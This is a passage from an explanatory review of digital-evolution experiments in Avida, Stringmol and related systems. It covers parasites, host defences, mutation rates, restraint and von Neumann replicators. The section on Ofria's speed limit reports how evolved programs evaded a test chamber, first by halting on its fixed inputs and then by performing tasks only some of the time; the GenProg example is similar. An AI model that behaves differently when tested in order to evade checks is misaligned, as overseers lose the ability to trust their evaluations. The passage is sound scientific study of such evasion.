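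Some functions survive without any reward because they share code with a rewarded function. All ten populations from one of Ostrowski's generalists kept OR, and all ten from another kept both AND and OR. Knockout tests showed that, in these ancestors, every instruction OR or AND needed was also essential for EQU, so breaking either function usually meant losing the reward for EQU. Across all ten generalists, functions were most likely to survive if they had no instructions essential only to them, and the chance of survival fell steeply as the number of those instructions rose.

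Performance of the unrewarded functions often increased too. Among populations from the generalist that always kept OR, those that performed EQU more often also performed OR more often, with a correlation of 0.81. Ostrowski tested whether OR and AND had survived only for lack of damaging mutations by running ten more populations from the generalist that had kept both, this time with no reward for any function, including EQU. All the functions disappeared in these populations.

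Two functions that share code can still evolve separately. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, a later paper on the same two generalists, describes the choice of ancestors for a test of whether linked functions could separate. In the dissertation's version of that test, Ostrowski rewarded one function of a pair and took processor time from programs that performed the other. Most functions could evolve independently, although they had increased together when there was no penalty for performing the unrewarded one.

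## Parasites over the long run: extinction, defence and complexity

Avida programs lost their logic functions once Ostrowski rewarded none of those functions. Parasites can make a function useful even when no experimenter rewards it, but they can also destroy the hosts they depend on. Barricelli's parasites often destroyed their hosts, while Ray's seemed to help more kinds of host survive. Experiments in Avida and in an artificial chemistry called Stringmol help explain why the outcomes differ.

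### Strings that copy each other

Stringmol is an artificial chemistry, a simulation in which molecules react according to fixed rules. Its molecules are short programs written as strings of symbols. Seven of the 33 symbols are instructions that move pointers, copy symbols or cut strings. The other 26 do nothing when they run, but they help determine which strings bind to each other.

Two strings that meet may bind, with a probability that depends on how well a stretch of one matches a stretch of the other. One of them then runs its program. The hand-written ancestor copies its partner, symbol by symbol, onto the partner's end and cuts the copy off. If R is the replicator and C the string it copies, the reaction is

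R + C → R + C + C

A replicator therefore multiplies only when another string copies it. If a mutation destroys its copying code, other replicators can still bind to it and copy it, which makes it a parasite. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) defines P as parasitic on R if R copies P but P does not copy R, so the same P may be a working replicator with a different partner.

As in Tierra, a shorter genome takes less time to copy, and a Stringmol parasite needs little more than the stretch that binds to a replicator. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021), the 65-symbol ancestor takes 230 steps to copy another ancestor but only 188 to copy an early parasite. These parasites also harm their hosts more directly than Tierra's, which ran the host's code on their own processors. While a Stringmol replicator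 is copying a parasite, it cannot copy another replicator, and no other string can copy it.

### Why populations collapse, and how space can save them

In the first Stringmol experiments, any string could meet any other, and populations soon died out. A simplified model shows why. Let R and P be the numbers of replicators and parasites, E the share of space that is empty, d the rate at which strings decay, and k_R and k_P the rates at which replicators copy each kind:

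dR/dt = k_R E R² − dR

dP/dt = k_P E R P − dP

The ratio P/R then grows at the rate (k_P − k_R) E R. If replicators copy parasites even slightly faster than they copy each other, the parasites' share keeps rising as long as copying continues. Parasites fill the space, and replicators become too scarce to replace those that decay. The replicators die out, followed by the parasites.

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each could bind only to a string in one of the eight surrounding cells. A new string went into an empty cell nearby, or was lost if there was none. They started each of 20 runs with 100 ancestors. Twelve populations went extinct, and eight were still active after two million steps.

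Fast-copying parasites appeared almost immediately, and extinction was most likely early on. Populations that survived this stage formed travelling waves. Replicators spread into empty space at the front of a wave, while parasites multiplied among the replicators at the back. Once the parasites had displaced the replicators around them, nothing nearby could copy them, so they decayed and left empty space for another wave. Parasites still displaced replicators locally, but they could not reach all of them at once. Replicators are less protected in a young colony, probably because it is small enough for parasites to overrun before any replicators have moved away.

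### Defences in the surviving populations

In seven of the eight surviving runs, replicators at first became shorter, as in Tierra, but copying hardly became faster. Later, in most runs, strings grew longer and reactions became slower, while the populations increased. Hickinbotham and colleagues traced the causes in one run by following the programs of its most common strings.

| Step of the run | Main feature of the replicator | Steps to copy its own kind | Steps spent on a parasite | Does it copy the parasite? |
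|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Ancestor's method | 230 | 188 | Yes |
| 600,000 | Self-scan | 183 | 129 | Yes |
| 680,000 | Check on the partner | 262 | 218 | No |
| 1,500,000 | Two further checks | 224 | 191 | No |

In the self-scan, a replicator overwrites itself with its own code, symbol by symbol, before it copies its partner. This changes nothing unless an error occurs, but it adds the same amount of time whether the partner is long or short, which reduces the parasite's advantage without removing it. With the self-scan, copying a replicator takes 42% longer than copying the parasite. If the self-scan accounts for 60 of the steps in the table's second row, then without it copying would take 123 steps for a replicator and 69 for the parasite, a difference of 78%.

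The self-scan also roughly doubles the mutation rate, because it uses the same error-prone copy instruction. New kinds of string appeared faster after the self-scan evolved. The higher mutation rate may have been only a side effect, since the experiment did not separate its benefits from those of slower copying.

The next defence was a check that distinguished the replicator's own kind from other strings. Partway through the reaction, the replicator's program passed control to its partner. A partner of the same kind had the code to pass control back, and copying then began. The old parasites lacked this code, so the replicator never reached its copy loop. The failed reaction also kept the parasite occupied for 218 steps, during which it could not bind to an unprotected replicator. But the check meant that protected replicators took 43% longer to copy their own kind than the earlier self-scanning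 ones.

The check tests for one piece of code, not for the ability to replicate, and new parasites soon passed it. They descended from protected replicators that had lost their copying ability but kept the code that satisfied the check, not from the old parasites. Replicators then evolved further checks. A parasite had to carry so much code to pass them all that it was hardly shorter than a replicator and had little advantage left. By step 1,500,000, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic, and the population had reached its peak.

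That peak was due mostly to resistance to parasites, not faster copying. When Hickinbotham and colleagues grew the common replicators of each period without mutation or parasites, those from step 1,500,000 did only slightly better than those from step 1,080,000.

Once parasites were rare, the checks no longer gave replicators a net advantage. Replicators became shorter and simpler, and parasites returned. One of the new parasites caused a replicator to cut off part of itself during the reaction. The remaining fragment could not copy itself, but it could copy the parasite in only 108 steps.

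All eight surviving populations evolved self-scanning and some way of making copying depend on the partner's code. The ancestor had two different binding sites that fitted each other, so a parasite with only one of them could bind to replicators without binding to other parasites. In all eight populations, later replicators used a site that bound to copies of itself, so parasites with that site wasted time binding to each other. These changes probably helped against parasites, since they evolved in every surviving population. However, the experiment has no parasite-free comparison, because mutation keeps turning replicators into parasites.

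### Parasites that share a host's task

Avida does allow that comparison, because its parasites are separate programs that the experimenter adds. *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011) describes how they work. A parasite lives inside a host and runs on the host's processor time. It copies its genome and tries to inject the copy into another, randomly chosen program. The infection succeeds only if the target is uninfected and performs at least one logic task that the parasite also performs.

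A host cannot give up all its tasks, because it must perform at least one to get the resource it needs to reproduce. To escape the parasites, it has to acquire a task they lack and drop the one it shares with them.

The experimenter sets how much of a host's processor time its parasite takes. When parasites took all of it, host and parasite numbers rose and fell in large cycles, like those of predators and prey. When they took half, the numbers stabilised. The main experiments used 80%, which leaves an infected host a fifth of its time, so it takes five times as long to reproduce.

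Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Hosts and parasites could at first perform only NOT, one of the two simplest tasks. Harder tasks brought no larger reward than easy ones, whereas in Lenski and colleagues' experiment the reward grew with difficulty. Zaman and colleagues measured a host's complexity as the smallest number of nand operations needed for its hardest task, from one for NOT to five for EQU.

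EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. Average complexity also rose faster and much further with parasites. It rose a little in hosts that evolved alone. Zaman and colleagues explain this small rise as a random walk with a floor, because hosts had to do at least the simplest task to reproduce but could also reproduce with a harder one.

Kelley, Hillary and colleagues found a similar result in another system, Symbulation, where parasites took 75% of a host's processor time (*Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*). EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, while hosts without parasites never evolved a task more complex than NOT. The infected populations went through about a quarter fewer generations, so extra generations do not explain their greater complexity.

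### Why hosts became more complex

Hosts can escape from parasites without evolving a harder task. The first new task that hosts evolved was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT. A hard task also does not protect a host from parasites that can perform it. Hosts and parasites could in principle have alternated between NOT and NAND forever.

Zaman and colleagues propose that parasites retain a "memory" of earlier hosts, and that hosts become more complex because they run out of simple tasks that would protect them. Individual parasites often performed four or five tasks, including tasks that few hosts still used, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to an old task could therefore still be infected. Only four of Avida's nine tasks need fewer than three nands, so if parasites can perform those four, a host needs a harder one to escape.

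Four controls test the explanation:

| Treatment | Host complexity |
|---|---|
| Parasites removed halfway through | Lower than with parasites throughout, higher than without any |
| One host and one parasite at a time, for 50 rounds | No different from hosts without parasites |
| Parasite types fixed in their mid-run proportions | Between hosts alone and full coevolution |
| Parasite types changed as in an earlier run, regardless of the current hosts | Between hosts alone and full coevolution |

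The experimenters designed the one-at-a-time treatment to remove the memory. In each round, they picked a mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a mutant parasite that could infect that host. Complexity stayed low, as the explanation predicts. But the treatment also removed competition within each population, so the loss of memory may not be the only reason complexity stayed low.

The fixed parasites give more direct support. They were diverse and had already evolved to infect many kinds of host. They pushed hosts towards harder tasks, but less than evolving parasites did, probably because a host that found a task that no parasite covered was safe from then on. Extinction cannot account for this weaker effect, because the fixed parasites died out in only three of 49 runs. The replayed parasites are harder to interpret, because they died out in 30 of the 50 runs and their hosts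 then evolved without them.

Another experiment began with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. The hosts escaped by switching to simpler tasks, and their complexity fell rapidly, which would not be expected if parasites favoured complexity as such. As the parasites caught up, host complexity levelled off at about the same level as in the runs that began with NOT, well above that of hosts without parasites. This fits the idea that parasites drive hosts away from tasks the parasites can already exploit. It also suggests that the rise in complexity depends on which tasks are available, since hosts with many equally simple tasks to choose from could have kept escaping without becoming more complex.

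Kelley and colleagues limited each host and each parasite to a single kind of task, so no parasite could carry a record of several earlier hosts. EQU still evolved about as often as in Avida, so a mixture of specialist parasites can apparently have the same effect as versatile ones.

In *Saved by the Symbiont*, by Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues, host deaths alone were not enough to promote complexity. Its parasites made hosts more likely to die in periodic episodes of stress. In control runs, the researchers killed similar numbers of hosts at random, and no population evolved XOR, NOR or EQU. These tasks evolved significantly more often when stress was frequent and parasites attacked hosts according to the tasks the hosts performed.

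Parasites also made hosts more likely to switch tasks when they mutated. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single replacement in the most common host genome from each run. Replacements that swapped one task for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. Among hosts that performed the same tasks, these replacements tended to be rarer in both groups but were still more common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. A lineage that can switch tasks in one step is more likely to escape when parasites evolve to infect it.

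### When parasites ruin a population and when they enrich it

Many Stringmol populations needed spatial structure to survive, but hosts in Avida did not. Avida placed offspring at random, and no host population there is reported to have died out. Laboratory RNA seems to behave more like Stringmol. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports that more frequent mixing hindered the replication of host RNA and reduced its diversity.

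Avida's hosts can survive without spatial refuges partly because they copy themselves and keep a fifth of their processor time when infected. Infection is also specific, so a host with a new task can be completely immune. The parasites died out in 12 of Zaman and colleagues' 50 runs with parasites, and in 11 of those 12 they did so after hosts had evolved XOR or EQU.

Binding specificity matters in Stringmol too. Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Maximizing the Adjacent Possible in Automata Chemistries*, put 300 replicators and 10 copies of a lethal parasite into a world without spatial structure. The replicators outlasted the parasite in 32 of 100 trials when binding depended on the strings' sequences, but in none when any two strings that met had to bind. Sequence-dependent binding sometimes failed, which slowed the parasite's spread, and replicators could mutate so that the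 parasite no longer bound to them. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of specificity, because the forced-binding version also changed where programs began to run.

Whether a defence lasts depends on how much it burdens the host. Stringmol's checks slowed replication and disappeared when parasites became rare. Hard tasks took Avida's hosts extra time, so selection did little to preserve them when there were no parasites. In a second experiment, Kelley and colleagues rewarded harder tasks with more resources, so hosts could benefit from them while also escaping parasites. The escaped hosts spread so quickly that parasites died out in 36 of 50 populations. Parasites were also no longer necessary for complexity, since every population without them evolved NOR or XOR.

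Parasites also have to do enough harm for a burdensome defence to benefit the hosts. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, when stress was rare and parasites killed only half of the hosts they matched, hosts evolved hard tasks no more often than under random killing. Under frequent stress, hosts in one run evolved XOR early and then began to lose it several times. Each time, more hosts died, and XOR became common again.

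## Avida: attempts to hold replication in check

Besides adding parasites to Avida, experimenters have tried to control replication itself, either by limiting how fast programs copy or by rewarding programs when they stop. The best-known attempt is a speed limit that Charles Ofria imposed on his programs. It grew out of research on how programs cope with frequent mutation.

### Slow programs that outcompete fast ones

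A lineage under heavy mutation can improve by copying faster or by becoming more robust to mutations. In 2001, Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Richard Lenski and Christoph Adami tested what happens when speed and robustness conflict. They founded two populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population four times the mutation rate of the other, keeping their environments otherwise identical. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

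In its 2001 announcement of the study, Caltech described the fast programs as sitting on a high, narrow peak and the slow ones on a lower, broader peak. Most steps away from a narrow peak lead steeply down, so mutation ruins many of the fast programs' offspring. On a broad peak, a mutated program is still nearly as good as its parent. The researchers called the result "survival of the flattest".

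The measure of robustness introduced earlier gives a rough idea of when the switch should happen. Let U be the average number of mutations per genome per copy and ν the fraction of single changes that do no harm. The share of offspring as fit as their parent is then about e^(−U(1 − ν)). If the fast program copies r times as fast as the slow one, the slow one wins when

U > ln(r) / (ν_slow − ν_fast)

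With r = 1.5, the switch comes at about two mutations per copy if the difference in robustness is 0.2, and at about one if the difference is 0.4. Both figures lie within the range of 0.5 to 3 that Comas and colleagues found when they repeated these contests. The formula is only approximate because it treats every harmful change as fatal and assumes that both genomes have the same length.

Selection can favor robustness even without a rival lineage. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that a population can raise its average fitness by becoming more robust, even while its individual programs copy more slowly. Frequent mutation fills a population with damaged programs, which lowers its fitness. Franklin, LaBar and Adami (2019) point out in *Mapping the Peaks* that selection can then recover some of the lost fitness through robustness. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) reports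 that lineages did this by separating vital stretches of code, which made the effects of different mutations independent but often slowed copying. Gupta and colleagues' programs instead packed several functions into the same instructions, so frequent mutation does not always produce the same kind of code.

The contests used only the 12 of 40 pairs that had a large gap in speed. They therefore show what happens when a fast program competes with a slower, more robust one, but not that high mutation usually produces slow programs.

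### A speed limit in three versions

While researching high mutation rates, Ofria wanted to study robustness on its own, but programs in his experiments could also gain by performing tasks, which raise merit and so speed up copying. He therefore tried to block every mutation that made a program copy faster. Lehman and colleagues describe the three versions of this limit.

In the first version, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test chamber. It deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and left the others in the population. Ofria expected copying speeds to stop improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise.

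He found that the chamber supplied the same input numbers in every test, while programs in the main world received random ones. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they read the chamber's numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the chamber, so the system did not remove them, and they copied quickly in the main world. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

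The chamber removed fast mutants that behaved the same way everywhere and spared those that halted when given a few particular numbers, so no program needed any notion of a test. The response would not need to be precise either. A program that halted whenever eight bits of its input matched the chamber's number would halt by accident on only one random input in 256, which would hardly slow it down. Lehman and colleagues do not say which instructions the programs used.

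In the second version, Ofria gave the chamber random inputs like those of the main world. This helped, but speeds continued to rise. Programs now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a program that performs a task half the time. It has a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, its descendants benefit from the task in the main world.

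A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose a task doubles copying speed and a program performs it with probability p. A new mutant of this kind passes the test with probability 1 − p, and its average speed in the main world is 1 + p. Offspring without mutations do not face the test. If a share m of offspring do carry mutations, and each of these again fails the test with probability p, the lineage grows relative to its slower rivals by a factor of

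(1 + p) × (1 − mp)

per generation. This assumes that the system compares each mutant with the speed its parent showed in the chamber, which was always slow because the parent survived.

| How often the program performs the task | Chance that the first mutant passes | Average speed | Growth factor if 20% of offspring are mutants | Growth factor if 50% are mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
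| 25% of the time | 75% | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| 75% of the time | 25% | 1.75 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Always | 0% | 2 | cannot begin | cannot begin |

A program that always performs the task never passes its first test. One that performs it half the time loses half of its mutated offspring, but more than makes up for the loss by copying faster. If half of all offspring are mutants, its lineage grows by 12.5% per generation relative to its rivals and can go from one program in 10,000 to half the population in about 80 generations.

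If every offspring carried a mutation, the factor would be 1 − p², so performing the task would never be an advantage. A larger reward would change that. If the task quadrupled speed, a program that performed it a third of the time would have an average speed of 2 and pass two thirds of its tests, so its lineage would grow by a third per generation even if every offspring were tested.

The third version worked. Ofria tracked copying speed along each lineage and, in real time, deleted any program that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors. The system now evaluated programs by what they did in the main world, with the inputs they received there, so standing still in a separate chamber no longer helped. Performing a task occasionally no longer helped either. A program that performed it with probability p would be deleted on just those occasions when it was about to benefit, so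 its lineage would grow by a factor of 1 − p. Occasional performance, which could be an advantage under the second version, was now always a handicap.

Ofria could enforce this rule because the simulator recorded every program's ancestry and could stop any program at any moment. The rule limited only speed, so robustness could still change, as he had intended.

This is a first-hand anecdote from Ofria, a co-author of the collection, not a controlled experiment. The collection does not report the number of runs or the copying speeds, or estimate how long each evasion took to evolve. Its editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", which favoured striking stories. The account is good evidence that populations can evolve to evade a test of this kind, and the calculation makes the second evasion unsurprising, but neither indicates how often such evasion would happen.

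The collection contains similar evasions by programs that do not copy themselves. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once limited the processor time a candidate program could use. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards the limit.

### When the mutation rate can evolve

The robust programs of 2001 could not lower their mutation rate, because the experimenters set it. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) gave each program its own rate, which its offspring inherited. In half of all copies, the rate changed slightly at random.

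To find the best fixed mutation rate, the researchers first ran populations of 3,600 programs at 15 different rates for about 15,000 generations, with 50 runs at each rate. Fitness rose most at about 4.6 mutations per genome per copy. But when rates could evolve, they settled far below this level. Populations that began at 0.001 mutations per copy increased their rate for a while, but it stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. Populations that began at 10 passed through the best rate on their way down.

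The reason is that a high mutation rate does its damage immediately, while its benefits come later. At 4.6 mutations per copy, fewer than 1% of offspring are exact copies. Even if half of all changes were harmless, only about one offspring in ten would be as fit as its parent. Clune and colleagues demonstrated the short-term advantage of low mutation rates by giving identical programs different fixed rates and letting them compete. In all 50 trials, programs with a mutation rate of zero, which could therefore never improve, eliminated those with the best long-term rate in fewer than 40 generations.

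Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was responsible. In standard Avida, a program often has to pass through worse versions before it reaches a better one. They built a simplified world in which the simulator did the copying and fitness depended only on how many instructions of one kind a ten-instruction genome contained. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when every step towards the best genome was an improvement, or when only a narrow stretch of poor genomes lay in the way, but they fell far below that value when the stretch was wide.

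A further test supported this explanation. Lineages with the best rate, 0.24 mutations per copy, competed against lineages with a rate of 0.06. Both began on the near side of a wide stretch of poor genomes, and the low-mutation lineage took over in 24 of 250 trials. When the experimenters placed a single high-mutation program on the far side in advance, the low-mutation lineage never took over. Low mutation rates therefore spread before a useful mutation appears. They also delay that mutation, which gives even lower rates time to spread.

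Selection can thus slow a lineage's drift from its design by favouring accurate copying, but it did not stop the drift in these experiments. Typical final fitness was 17 times the ancestor's in populations that began with the low mutation rate and about 40,000 times in those that began with the high one. At the best fixed rate, it was almost 300 trillion times the ancestor's. Accurate copying took no extra time in Avida. Clune and colleagues expect mutation rates to settle at a higher level where accuracy has a drawback, as it does in some viruses.

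### Programs that stop copying in a crowd

Ofria's limit came from outside the programs. In *Evolving Cooperative, Energy-Conserving, Agent-Based Systems*, Beckmann (2010) made groups of programs compete and found that restraint can also evolve as part of a program's own behaviour. He modelled this work on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release signal molecules and change their behaviour when a high concentration of these molecules indicates a dense population.

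Beckmann divided each population into 400 groups, each on its own grid of 25 cells. A single program founded each group and filled it with exact copies, since he had turned mutation off within groups. After a fixed period, he scored every group by the energy it had left:

fitness = 1 + (remaining energy / initial energy)

A group whose founder failed to copy itself scored only 1, so programs could not succeed by doing nothing. Higher-scoring groups were more likely to found new groups, each from one mutated copy of the original founder's genome. The number of copies a program had made within its group did not count. By design, this score removed the usual advantage of copying as often as possible.

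Every instruction used the same amount of energy, and a program lost its remaining energy when another program's offspring replaced it. Groups could therefore save energy only by copying less. In three versions of the experiment, which differed in how programs could turn to face their neighbours, population control evolved in 15, 14 and 14 of their 20 runs. Births fell to about 30 to 35 per group.

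The programs held each other back by sending messages. When a program receives a message, it interrupts its normal work and runs a separate section of code, if it has one. In the genome with the strongest restraint, a program that received no messages sent three of its own and then copied itself. If it received a message, it sent three more and could not return to copying until it had dealt with every message waiting for it. On a sparse grid, most messages went to empty cells and had no effect. Once the grid became crowded, each interruption caused others, and the programs kept one another permanently busy handling messages.

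Across the 15 successful runs in the version Beckmann studied most closely, programs stopped copying once they filled about 80% of the cells. The most restrained genome stopped at 67%. When Beckmann disabled messages, the groups quickly filled their grids, ran out of energy and died, so the messages were responsible for the restraint. He also moved the programs to grids of 625 and 2,500 cells, where copying stopped at about the same density. The behaviour therefore depended on crowding rather than on a count of births suited to the original grid.

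In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, groups also had to collect information from their surroundings. They evolved to limit their size when each group passed a small amount of its leftover energy to the group it founded. The programs took longer to copy themselves, which saved energy but made it harder to collect information, and they evolved a compromise between the two.

### Programs that die for their relatives

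Programs can also benefit their relatives by dying. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, gave Avida an instruction that could kill the program that ran it. The instruction worked only 5% of the time, so a program that carried it could usually still reproduce. In one version, each such death gave the offspring of nearby relatives five times as much processor time. In another, it cut the processor time of the offspring of nearby non-relatives to a fifth. Programs counted as relatives if their 100-instruction genomes differed in at most three places. The experimenters removed all rewards for tasks, so only these deaths could change a program's processor time.

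After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of programs attempted the instruction when it helped relatives, and 7.1% did when it harmed others. In control runs, where a death had no effect on neighbours, 0.09% did. Each treatment had 30 runs, and both differences from the controls are far too large to be due to chance. If each program that used the instruction tried it once, about one program in 160 died this way in the runs where deaths helped relatives.

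Biologists explain such behaviour with Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton. A costly act can spread if

r × b > c

where c is the actor's loss of reproduction, b is the gain to others, and r measures how much more likely than average those others are to carry the same gene. When programs first evolved the instruction in the version that helped relatives, each death benefited about 20 of the 24 neighbours within range. The gene could gain even though its carrier died, provided that enough of those neighbours carried it too.

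The gain depended on which programs counted as relatives. Vostinar and colleagues varied the number of differences allowed between relatives from zero, which included only identical programs, to 100, which included every program.

| Differences allowed between relatives | Attempted it when death helped relatives | Attempted it when death harmed others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
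| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The 10.32% here and the 12.5% above appear to describe the same treatment, and Vostinar and colleagues do not explain the difference. The contrast with the bottom row is large enough that the discrepancy does not matter.

When every neighbour counted as a relative, each death helped programs that lacked the instruction as much as those that carried it. After 2,000 updates, an average of 18 of the 24 neighbours that benefited lacked the instruction, compared with fewer than five when relatives could differ in at most three places. In the version where a death harmed unrelated programs, treating every program as a relative meant that a death harmed none.

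When only identical programs counted as relatives, a helpful death reached too few of them, benefiting only about seven programs early in the runs instead of 20. This narrow definition had the opposite effect on harmful deaths, because it left more neighbours to harm.

This kind of death does not hold back the population's growth. In the version that helps relatives, a program's death makes its neighbours' offspring copy up to five times as fast, and the instruction spreads because it leads to more copies of itself. The simulator also identified relatives perfectly, by comparing entire genomes. With a less reliable method, more of the benefit would probably go to programs without the instruction.

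### When restraint persisted

In these experiments, restraint persisted when it increased the number of descendants that also held back. This happened in Avida's death experiment when the benefit went mostly to other programs that carried the trait, and in Beckmann's groups when all the members were copies of one founder and energy savings determined which founders left descendants. Ofria's limit lasted only because the system kept deleting every program that exceeded it, and did not depend on any benefit to the programs.

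Beckmann tested how much his groups depended on every member responding to messages. He damaged some programs at birth so that they either could not send messages or could not be interrupted by them, and their descendants inherited the fault. He exposed 16 established restrained genomes to these programs for one competition period. About 9% of groups (549 of 6,400) died when 10% of births produced programs that could not send messages, compared with 88% when 10% of births produced programs that could not be interrupted.

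The difference makes sense because neighbours can still stop a program that cannot send, but one that cannot receive continues copying after its neighbours have stopped and fills the group with descendants that do the same. With 30 births and a 10% fault rate, the chance that a group contains at least one such program is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. With a 1% fault rate, it is 26%.

Restraint was also less likely to evolve when programs that could not receive were common. In runs that began with unrestrained ancestors, it evolved only if less than about 5% of births produced such programs.

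Lineages had time to adapt when the fault rate rose gradually. Beckmann started new runs from the restrained genomes and raised the rate from 1% to 10%, by one percentage point every 500 competition periods. All 160 runs with programs that could not send stayed restrained to the end, and they evolved to stop copying at a lower density, about 65% on average. With programs that could not receive, all 160 runs stayed restrained up to a fault rate of 6%, but only six were still restrained at 10%.

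Beckmann then removed the faulty programs and tested the final genomes on their own. Only the genomes from the same six runs still stopped copying when crowded. The lineages in the other 154 runs had lost the behaviour, so removing the programs that had undermined it did not restore it.

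## Replicators built from a stored description

The restraint in Beckmann's programs was part of the code they ran and copied, so any program that lost it passed the loss on to its descendants. Von Neumann's design of the late 1940s separates the code a replicator runs from the information it passes on. Few experimenters have released such replicators into evolving worlds. In Avida, one mutation was enough to turn a description-based replicator into a self-copier, whereas replicators that compiled their own source code became more complex and more efficient.

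### Constructor, copier, controller and description

The design consists of working machinery and a passive description. Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, uses von Neumann's labels for the parts of the machinery:

- A, the constructor, decodes a description and builds the machine it describes.
- B, the copier, duplicates the description without decoding it.
- C, the controller, runs A and B in turn and releases the finished offspring.
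- D is any other machinery, which plays no part in reproduction.

Given the description of a machine X, the replicator builds X and attaches a copy of the description. If X is the replicator's own machinery, A + B + C + D, the offspring is identical to its parent. The description doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it.

Von Neumann wanted to explain how machines could produce machines more complex than themselves. In manufacturing, the machine tool is usually more complex than the parts it makes. He took his solution from Alan Turing's universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if it has a description of it. A sufficiently general constructor can likewise build any machine from its description, including one more complex than itself. If a change to the description adds something to D, the part of the machine not needed for reproduction,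 the same constructor (A), copier (B) and controller (C) can build the larger machine and copy the longer description. The larger machine can therefore reproduce too. This argument shows that complexity can grow, but not that selection will favour the growth. Pesavento reports in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the design first ran in 1994, on a grid with slightly extended rules.

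McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp write in *Who Needs Genomes?* that von Neumann had two reasons for not having the machine copy itself directly. A working machine may change while it is being copied, and the inside of a solid object is hard to inspect without taking it apart. Neither problem arises for a program in computer memory, which another program can read without disturbing it. McMullin and colleagues suggest that a stored description has a different advantage in digital worlds. If the description also encodes the constructor, the decoding rule can evolve, and that changes which new machines a single mutation can produce.

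### Mutations in the description and in the machinery

A self-copier passes on a change anywhere in its code. In von Neumann's design, the effect depends on where the change occurs:

| Location of the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Machinery | May harm the replicator, but its offspring do not inherit the change |
| Description of D | Descendants inherit the change and can still reproduce |
| Description of A, B or C | Descendants usually cannot reproduce |

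A copying error in the description takes effect one generation late. The first offspring has an altered description but normal machinery, because its parent decoded the original. When this offspring reproduces, it decodes the altered description and builds offspring with altered machinery.

Von Neumann expected mutations in the description of the constructor to cause sterility, because they change the decoding rule while the rest of the description is still written for the old one. McMullin and colleagues agreed that this would usually happen, but thought there would be exceptions. If a mutation changes only how the constructor decodes a symbol that the rest of the description does not use, the offspring can still build working machinery.

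McMullin and colleagues tested this in Tierra in 2001, with an ancestor that decoded its description using a lookup table that gives an instruction for each symbol. Some descendants had altered tables and still copied themselves accurately. When the researchers combined one descendant's description with the original ancestor's machinery, the combination could not recreate the descendant, which confirmed that the decoding rule had changed. They considered the result preliminary and did not expect such simple changes to affect evolution much.

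### How the Avida replicator became a self-copier

Tomonori Hasegawa and Barry McMullin built a replicator of this kind for Avida. It had 644 instructions, half for the machinery and half for the description, while Avida's standard self-copier has 15. The machinery included a 28-entry lookup table that reversed the numbering of the instructions, so that 0 stood for 27 and 1 for 26. The replicator had no D, the machinery for functions other than reproduction.

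Hasegawa ran 30 populations in a world with room for 3,600 programs. Each run lasted about 29 times as long as the ancestor needed to reproduce, and about 11% of offspring contained a copying error. In six runs, a program with a mutated description became the most common. In four others, the most common program had changed only in its machinery. The ancestor remained the most common in the other 20.

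Hasegawa traced one of the six mutants step by step. The mutation had changed one symbol in its description, which replaced an instruction in the decoding loop that saves a number with one that subtracts 1. The mutant then reproduced as follows:

1. The decoding loop lost one of its saved numbers and stopped after two passes instead of 322. The first pass wrote the correct instruction, but the second wrote a wrong one.
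2. Because of the lost number, the copy loop started at the second instruction of the whole program instead of at the start of the description.
3. The copy loop copied the remaining 643 instructions, including the machinery, and overwrote the wrong one.

The offspring was a complete copy of its parent, and any later change to the machinery would also be inherited. Hasegawa's execution records show where the mutant saved time:

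| Work per offspring | Ancestor | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding, 128 steps per pass | 41,216 | 256 |
| Copying, 34 steps per pass | 10,948 | 21,862 |
| Other steps | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 52,218 | 22,172 |

The mutant reproduced 2.4 times as fast as its ancestor. When Hasegawa put the two in the same world without mutation, the mutant displaced the ancestor. The mutant still carried the old description but decoded only one instruction from it correctly. Hasegawa had turned off insertions and deletions, so the mutant could not easily lose this useless code.

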